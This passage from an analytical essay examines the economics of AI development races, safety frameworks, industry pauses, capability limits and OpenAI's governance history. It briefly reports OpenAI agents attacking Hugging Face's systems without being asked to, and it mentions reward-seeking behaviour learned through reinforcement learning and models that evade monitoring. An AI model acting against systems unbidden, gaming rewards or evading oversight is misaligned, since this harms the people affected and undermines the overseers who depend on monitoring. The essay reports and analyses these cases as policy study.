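In Gans's model, a second company can enter with a product that is as good as the first company's, or that some users prefer. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to expect the leader to have an advantage. Using an AI system produces data that improves it, which attracts more users. A laboratory with the best AI can use it to build the next version faster. And customers who have fitted an AI agent into their work and taught it their habits lose something by switching.

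Any of these would make preemption easier. Suppose that switching away from safe AGI costs each user 2. If safe AGI is priced at 4, the second group will now pay a newcomer only 6, not 8, and the rival's revenue falls from 400 to 300. The rival would then stay out if development cost more than 300, rather than 400. This is a real weakness in Gans's case that entry is likely. But his model also leaves out the possibility that the second company will spend less by learning from the first. If the leader spent 500 and an imitator could catch up for 300, the imitator would enter and preemption would fail again.

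An advantage for the leader would let a careful winner hold on to the market, but it also gives every company a stronger reason to cut testing short. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. If a deployed system turns out to be unsafe, the company that deployed it pays for only part of the damage. A company that deploys early gets a larger share of the market. The bigger that advantage is, the more likely the companies are to deploy too soon, even when they would earn more in total if both waited.

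### Cheap safety and the customers who want it

Gans's one consolation is that the profit-seeking monopolist will sell some safe AGI for its own reasons. This depends on safety being cheap. In the example, adding a safe version raises the monopolist's revenue from 600 to 800. If making AGI safe costs more than 200, the company will instead sell unrestricted AGI to all 100 users at 6, and twice as many people will use the unrestricted version as would if it sold both.

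Gans sees a modest role for socially minded organisations, which is to make safe AGI easier to produce so that profit-seeking companies have more reason to sell it. Suppose safety research cuts the cost of a safe version from 250 to 150. The monopolist now gains 50 by offering one, and the number of people using unrestricted AGI falls from 100 to 50. An organisation could achieve this without building AGI or beating rivals to it, if it gave its research away. But this option may not be available if Anthropic is right that such research requires building the most advanced models.

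The consolation also depends on how users' tastes vary. McAfee showed that selling a limited product is unprofitable if every customer values it at the same fraction of the full product's value. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 60% as much as unrestricted AGI to everyone, so that the first group values it at 3.6 and the second at 6. The monopolist can then earn at most 560 by selling both, but still earns 600 by selling only unrestricted AGI, so it sells no safe AGI. Gans's result holds only if the limits bother some people much more than others. That seems plausible for limits that block only a few dangerous uses, but less plausible for limits that make an AI slower or more hesitant at everything.

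No customer in the model prefers safe AGI, which may understate the socially minded developer's chances. A hospital or bank that would have to pay for an AI's mistakes might pay more for a version that made fewer. Suppose the first group values safe AGI at 8 and unrestricted AGI at 6, and the second group's values stay the same. The socially minded developer can now charge 7 without losing the first group to a rival. It earns 350 and could cover a development cost of 300 despite the competition.

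Customers who value safety can keep a careful developer in business, but this does nothing to reduce the harm, because the second group still buys unrestricted AGI. The rival can charge them the full 10, since safe AGI at 7 costs more than it is worth to them. The rival therefore earns 500, up from 400, and becomes harder to keep out.

### Which harms the model counts

A more basic objection is that Gans measures harm by how much unrestricted AGI people use. This measure suits misuse, because limits on a product can stop a user from getting dangerous help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it suits loss of control much less well. An AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend may be dangerous in the laboratory before anyone has bought either version, and a "safe" product may come from the same dangerous system.

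In the earlier racing models, the danger comes from the rush to finish. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) takes the same view, with the risk depending on how developers divide their resources between speed and safety. If so, who wins matters a great deal, because a careful winner might build AGI more safely even if a rival later sold an identical range of products. Gans's model can't be used to assess this benefit, since every developer in it can make safe AGI cheaply and chooses only what to sell.

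The number of users can be a misleading measure of risk even where misuse is the main worry. Suppose that each user of unrestricted AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A catastrophe is then 99.5% likely with fifty users and 99.8% likely with sixty. The extra unrestricted use that worries Gans would hardly matter, and only keeping unrestricted AGI off the market altogether would help much. If the typical harm were smaller and more local, such as fraud, going from fifty users to sixty would increase it by about a fifth. Gans's advice not to compete makes most sense for these smaller harms.

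His developer also ignores the good that safe AGI would do, although a mission like OpenAI's covers far more than limiting dangerous products. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, study a different kind of socially minded AI company, a monopoly that cares about profit, public welfare and avoiding disruption to people's jobs. They set existential risk aside. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

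The paper starts from a standard rule for a monopolist's most profitable price P, (P − MC)/P = 1/ε, where MC is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε measures how strongly customers react to a change in price. For a socially minded company, it replaces the 1 with a number M that reflects the company's other aims. Concern for the public's welfare usually lowers M, because cheaper AI reaches more people, while concern for jobs raises it. If ε is 2, a company interested only in profit charges twice MC, while a company with M at one-half charges only a third more than MC.

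Lehr and Restrepo conclude from American data on 525 jobs that a socially minded company should generally charge less than the most profitable price, except perhaps in the short run while workers adjust. In Gans's model, low prices for safe AGI lead a rival to sell more of the unrestricted version. The two results are compatible because Lehr and Restrepo assume an AI that is already safe and a company with no competitors. But together they show that knowing a company is socially minded is not enough to determine what it should do. In the example, competition saves the 100 original users 2 each, or 200 in total, and lets ten more people use unrestricted AGI. A developer with a broad mission might reasonably enter the market if those ten would do little damage, while Gans's developer would stay out however large the saving.

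### Does the model call for a government project?

Gans concludes that, if people want safety to last, his analysis points to "a government-run endeavour — and a global one at that". The model partly supports making it global, because a profit-seeking company in any country that allowed unrestricted AGI could enter the market and undo what others had achieved.

The model gives much less support to the idea that governments should run the project. It doesn't include a government, so it can't compare a public laboratory with other policies, such as taxing unrestricted AGI. In the example, a tax of 5 on each copy would leave the monopolist with only 5 from a sale to the second group at 10. It would earn more by selling them safe AGI at 6, so it would drop the unrestricted version and earn 600. The socially minded developer also earns 600, so the profit-seeking one would lose its advantage in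 the race. An enforceable ban would have the same effect, and neither measure would require the state to build anything.

A smaller tax would help the socially minded developer without making it unnecessary. With a tax of 2, a rival facing safe AGI at 4 would keep only 300 of its 400 in revenue. The socially minded developer could then preempt the rival at a development cost of, say, 350, which it could not do without the tax. Gans asks whether socially minded governance can control AGI by itself. Even if it can't, it could still be useful alongside regulation.

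Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model. They recommend making companies liable for more of the harm they cause, and regulating the release of risky systems directly where liability is not enough. But they assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further damage, which may not be true of AGI. If a release is irreversible, a later tax or lawsuit comes too late, which strengthens the case for controlling development itself. That argument is based on the nature of the technology and depends little on Gans's analysis of prices.

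Others have reached different views about public ownership without relying on his model. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for it partly on the grounds that competing companies waste resources by repeatedly training similar models. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to corporations that have shareholders around the world and work within a framework set by governments.

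A public project would not have to break even, since taxpayers could cover its losses, and a government could also ban private competitors. Both advantages matter in the model, but they reduce harm only if the government shares the aim of Gans's socially minded developer. A state that wanted unrestricted AGI for its own army would be one of the users who pay extra for it, and could ensure that somebody built it.

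## Can a cautious developer make its rivals more careful?

In Gans's model, a socially minded developer influences its rivals only through the prices they can charge, and competing with them does no good. In other economists' models, developers choose how carefully they build AGI. In some of these models, a cautious developer can influence its rivals because they fear a disaster too.

### Why one developer's caution can slow another

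In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays AGI. When the same resources are split among more companies, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

An example with invented figures, much simpler than the paper's model, shows why a rival's choice matters. Two developers each choose to work fast or carefully. A fast developer's AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful developer's has a 10% chance. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. Otherwise, the fast one wins three times out of four. Each developer's payoff is 100 for winning safely, 0 for losing to a safe rival, and −100 for a disaster, whoever causes it.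 The table shows a developer's average payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 35 | −2.5 |
| **Developer is fast** | 27.5 | 5 |

Each developer does best by copying the other. If both are fast, the chance of disaster is 30%, and neither gains by slowing down alone. But if one of them can commit to working carefully whatever happens, the other earns 35 by doing the same and only 27.5 by racing. The chance of disaster then falls to 10%, and both developers are better off. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work, describes the same effect in the full model, where competitors should also slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution.

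A commitment to caution can make a rival more careful only if the rival believes it and cares about the disaster. The rival has reason to doubt the commitment, because a developer that stays careful against a fast rival gets −2.5 but could get 5 by racing, so it will be tempted to give up. If the rival ignored the harm from a disaster, it would get 52.5 by racing against a careful developer and 45 by being careful too, so the commitment would only give it the lead.

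With more developers, everybody can expect to lose from the race. Three fast developers would each win a third of the time and expect −6.7, but one that dropped out would expect −30 because the other two would keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer companies than the same critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

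In their model, a public project that puts safety first is also useful, but only in some circumstances. In the example, if two private developers are already racing, a careful newcomer wins one time in seven and cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to about 27%. If both are being careful, the newcomer may do harm, because each of them now expects a payoff of 20 whether it stays careful or speeds up, and so no longer has a reason to hold back. But if the newcomer would share its AGI, making its victory worth, say, 40 to each of the others, they would expect 36.7 from staying careful and 30 from speeding up. Whether a public project encourages private developers to be careful therefore depends on how much they would mind losing to it.

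### Restraint between companies that only want profit

A social purpose may not be necessary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety research can handle. Once the more advanced company goes beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

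Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and that safety research advances at 40% of their top speed. If both companies kept to the speed of safety research, profits would grow by 4% a year, 6 points less. Both are better off doing so if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 6% a year. The general threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

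Companies may still fail to reach the better outcome. Of the two patterns, only racing can last when risk is low, and only pacing can last when risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, so two companies might race simply because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took any of the harm to society into account. In Tan's model, by contrast, caring more about a shared disaster changes nothing once a rival is certain to race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A cautious developer that wants others to hold back therefore has to let them see what it is doing.

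### Should anyone subsidise the cautious developer?

A government or a supplier of computing power could help the cautious developer directly by charging it less. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examine this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their contest, the probability that developer i wins is

q_i = p_i / Σp_j

where p is the performance of a developer's system and the sum covers all the developers. The earlier example follows the same rule, with a performance of 3 for a fast developer and 1 for a careful one. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its payoff is

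u_i = σ_i q_i − (1 − Σσ_j q_j) d_i − r(X_s,i + X_p,i)

Here σ_i is the chance of avoiding disaster if developer i wins, and d_i is the developer's loss if a disaster happens. The first term is the expected value of the prize, which is worth 1 to the winner. The second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is spending on computing power. If two equal developers each have a 90% chance of a safe result, lose 1 in a disaster and spend 0.1 on computing, each has a payoff of 0.45 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.25.

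A large enough subsidy to any one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A cautious developer is one that recognises how hard it is to make AI safe, when its rivals think it is easier. With a modest subsidy, the cautious developer is usually the right one to subsidise only if it is much more cautious than its rivals.

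The results are even less encouraging if "cautious" means having more to lose from a disaster. In many of the cases tested, subsidising the less cautious developer is then safer, because helping the cautious one makes its rival cut corners to keep up. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure to do this, and the cautious developer does not cut its own safety spending as much as the rival would when it falls behind.

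Jensen and colleagues tested these findings on a computer over a range of cases but did not prove them. The case for helping a much more cautious developer also fails if every developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. Finally, every developer in the model wants the prize, so one that cared purely about safety, as Gans's nearly does, could behave differently.

Gans is more pessimistic mainly because, in his model, unrestricted AGI harms other people but never the profit-seeking company that sells it. A rival's caution therefore gives that company no reason to be careful. His model also lets a second company enter after the first, whereas the contests have a single winner.

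### The race to the top

Anthropic's own argument depends more on setting an example than on binding itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the company's chief executive thinks its "race to the top" works. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Detailed public accounts of the risks also help society oversee the whole industry.

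Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. Many people have told Anthropic that they joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This mechanism is believable because good AI researchers are scarce. But Amodei doesn't name any practice or company, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

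In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. His larger objection is that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. If so, competitors could match them and remain unsafe.

### Written safety frameworks

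The best-known example is the written safety framework, which typically lists the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei, in a June 2025 newspaper article, wrote that the three companies' policies were similar.

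The order of events fits his theory, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic probably had more influence on what these documents looked like than on whether they were written.

Amodei warned in the 2025 article that companies might become less willing to disclose such things as their models grew more powerful, and that the law might have to require it. The commitments were also becoming more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop scaling up or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind.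 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on.

Kaplan's reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example, a developer that stays careful while its rival races reduces the chance of disaster only from 30% to 25%, and makes sacrifices to do so. But a promise to be careful whatever happens could have persuaded the rival to slow down. The old policy was a weak version of that promise because Anthropic could rewrite it, and eventually did.

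Companies can also copy bad examples. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for AI legislation. One is that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main one, and that the weaker one contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. Anthropic wrote it to comply with California's SB 53.

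OpenAI has since tried to set its own example. Altman said in September 2026 that the older frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any major round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea of safety cases.

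### Holding back Mythos

Publishing a document requires little sacrifice. Anthropic made a much larger one in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could repair important software first. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Mythos* that the only earlier model initially withheld from the public was OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

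Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is good evidence that Anthropic gave up some of its advantage by being cautious. It also suggests that rivals did not slow down in response, because a lead shrinks when competitors keep advancing.

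Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's costly decisions, including this one, were real sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations sometimes forced the company to act as it did. A company that cared only about profit might also have hesitated to sell such a model to anyone who could pay, for fear of lawsuits or government action.

Some of the benefit did not depend on rivals' behaviour. Once an organisation has repaired a flaw, nobody can exploit it, even with an AI model from a much less careful company. The models of racing leave out this kind of protection. In them, a cautious developer can reduce the danger by winning or slowing others down, but not by making the world harder to damage.

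### Evaluators and pauses

The clearest case of imitation came in September 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei responded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) with a three-step plan to slow AI development. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second step required cooperation between companies in democratic countries, and the third, agreements with authoritarian governments.

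Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon supported the plan. Altman also said that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators, as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI adopted a specific measure soon after Anthropic proposed it, so Anthropic's example very likely mattered. But the incident had been OpenAI's own, so it had an unusually strong reason to reassure people. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given its evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

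Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the plan, arguing that letting outsiders watch is a serious step but does not slow development. Governments were less receptive than Anthropic's competitors. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic.

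Both companies later reported pauses of their own. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

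Neither company seems to have made the other pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links OpenAI's decision to a series of security incidents at the company. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing for a public share offering. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, which is the hidden-information problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

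The pauses were also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but continued smaller-scale research. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

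### A shared limit on capability

If no developer wants to slow down alone, a limit could be applied to all of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8.

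On November 30 Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal for the industry. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor what their models were doing. The plan did not specify who would enforce the limits. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's version also did not specify what progress in monitoring would be enough or who would verify it.

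Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and arguing that loss was not a good enough measure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
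| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pretraining without changing its loss. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He preferred combining several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

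His objection is strong, and OpenAI partly agrees with it. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. But companies also have an interest in which measure is chosen, since a limit on loss would bind whichever company was best at pretraining.

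The exchange did produce some imitation, with OpenAI going first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for revealing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own figures twelve days after Pachocki's post. The timing suggests that OpenAI's openness put pressure on Anthropic, much as Amodei's theory would predict. But the companies were sharing information, and they still had no agreed limit.

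OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capabilities, so OpenAI did not get the idea of a limit from Anthropic's recent essays. Anthropic's call for a slower pace may have made the idea easier to revive.

American competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage companies from testing each other's models or agreeing to pause. Amodei wants government help with this. Altman thinks companies can start without an antitrust exemption. Some steps, such as admitting auditors, need no agreement with a competitor.

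Support for common limits does not prove that a company has a social conscience. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may want industry-wide rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why the leaders of ordinary profit-seeking companies also backed Amodei's plan. Fudenberg and Koh mention a less flattering explanation, that government intervention could protect established companies from new competitors.

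### The extra competitor

One objection is that a safety-minded company still adds a competitor to the race. The example of the fast and careful developers shows how this could increase the risk. Two careful developers have good reason to stay careful. If two equally careful developers join them, each of the four expects 12.5 from staying careful but 15 from speeding up. Once one speeds up, the others do best to follow, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 30%, even though all of them are as well-intentioned as before.

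Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also "accelerates the field". Calvin's list gives an idea of the scale, with $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the data came from the weeks just before and after Amodei called for a slower pace.

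Anthropic's responsibility for the industry's speed depends on what would have happened without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic sold a product, so the industry may have had little restraint left for Anthropic to weaken. In the example, adding a careful developer to two fast ones makes disaster slightly less likely. Without Anthropic, some of its staff and money would also have gone to its rivals. But a strong competitor gives the others a reason to invest more, and this effect could easily be larger than the benefit of a few shared safety practices, though nobody can measure either well.

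The case for Anthropic's strategy also depends on whether the company needs to lead. According to Calvin, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei's November essay says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that a close follower could publish safety research, give evaluators access and recruit people who care about safety, while doing less to push other developers forward. Anthropic's best answer is Mythos. A follower could not have given defenders a head start, because a rival would already have had a model that could find the same flaws.

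## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI?

OpenAI started with even less financial pressure than the socially minded developer in Gans's model, because its donors did not expect their money back. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They and other donors, including Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

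Because OpenAI had no shareholders, its board could have slowed a project, given it away or closed it without losing any investor's money. OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. But the founders had badly underestimated the cost of their research. OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations, and by 2019 it wanted billions.

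### The promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a like-minded project neared AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. This was a demanding test for a board that put its mission first. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify such a promise to their shareholders, but OpenAI's board did not have that difficulty. In 2019, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its own investors got nothing.

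However, the promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival's values were acceptable, how close the rival was to AGI, and what the terms would be in each case. No rival could demand help, and OpenAI has never publicly offered it.

The typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, may now be near. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, notes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If OpenAI's closest rivals are a few months ahead or behind, the same forecast implies that they might also reach that point within two years.

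Yet the promise is missing from *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published in April. He expects only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and in 2025 OpenAI told two state attorneys general that it would keep using the Charter's principles. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But a rival would be unwise to count on the promise, because OpenAI interprets it for itself and no longer repeats it.

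### Profit with a ceiling

In 2019, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company whose main legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI put a warning about this in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork.

The nonprofit's board had eight members at the time, three of them employees. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the new company. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. In theory, the board could block a profitable release, withhold payouts or dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could outvote it.

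The hundredfold cap applied only to the first investors, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. If so, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's figure of $1.3 trillion, which assumes a hundredfold return on Microsoft's $13 billion, is probably far too high. A ninefold return would be $117 billion. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. A cap that the company can loosen when it needs money is a weak limit, though the nonprofit still had a claim on all returns above the cap.

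The board also needed information to use its formal powers. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board had the power to stop the product that set off the commercial race, but it would have needed to know about the release in advance.

### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. On November 17, four of them, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news minutes before the public.

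Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, was among them. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, initially made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

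The directors could have refused. The New York Times reported that Toner had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. As a matter of law this was a respectable position, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the survival of the business. In practice it offered them very little. If nearly all the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have continued the same work with the same supplier of computing power, under the directors of an ordinary company. The board could dismiss one man but could not keep the organisation that it was meant to govern. (Whether employees and suppliers generally pull companies away from their missions is a larger question, which the economists' theory of drift addresses.)

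In return, the outgoing directors got Altman to give up his board seat temporarily and accept an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had followed a breakdown in trust and was not caused by worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the directors, including about the company's safety processes.

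The episode is strong evidence that the right to appoint and dismiss a chief executive may give a board little power when the staff can leave together. People often cite it as proof that a nonprofit cannot restrain an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it blocked a particular dangerous model and explained why. The directors never made such a case to the employees, who had no public reason to side with them. The employees also had a good deal to lose, since a sale of their shares was pending at a reported company valuation of $86 billion.

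### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and spent the proceeds on charity. The change was urgent because some of the money from new investors depended on it. SoftBank, for example, could halve a planned $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

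The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped this plan, not the nonprofit's board. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC.

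In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it complied fully with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly. It never had to prove this in court because it changed the plan first.

The reversal is the best evidence in OpenAI's history that the nonprofit form mattered. A state attorney general has no comparable power to stop an ordinary company from dropping its mission. But the form worked by giving public officials a right to intervene, whereas the original idea was that conscientious directors would restrain the company from within.

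### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The recapitalisation, which exchanged the old stakes for ordinary shares, took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, which would entitle it to more shares if OpenAI's value rose more than tenfold within 15 years.

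With investors' returns no longer capped, the exchange leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company but much worse off if AGI transforms the economy, the outcome the cap was designed for. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, paid before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually had $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules but would now receive $260 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI had $10 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules but would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Ending the cap also brings back a temptation that OpenAI had wanted the cap to remove, to chase unlimited value by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

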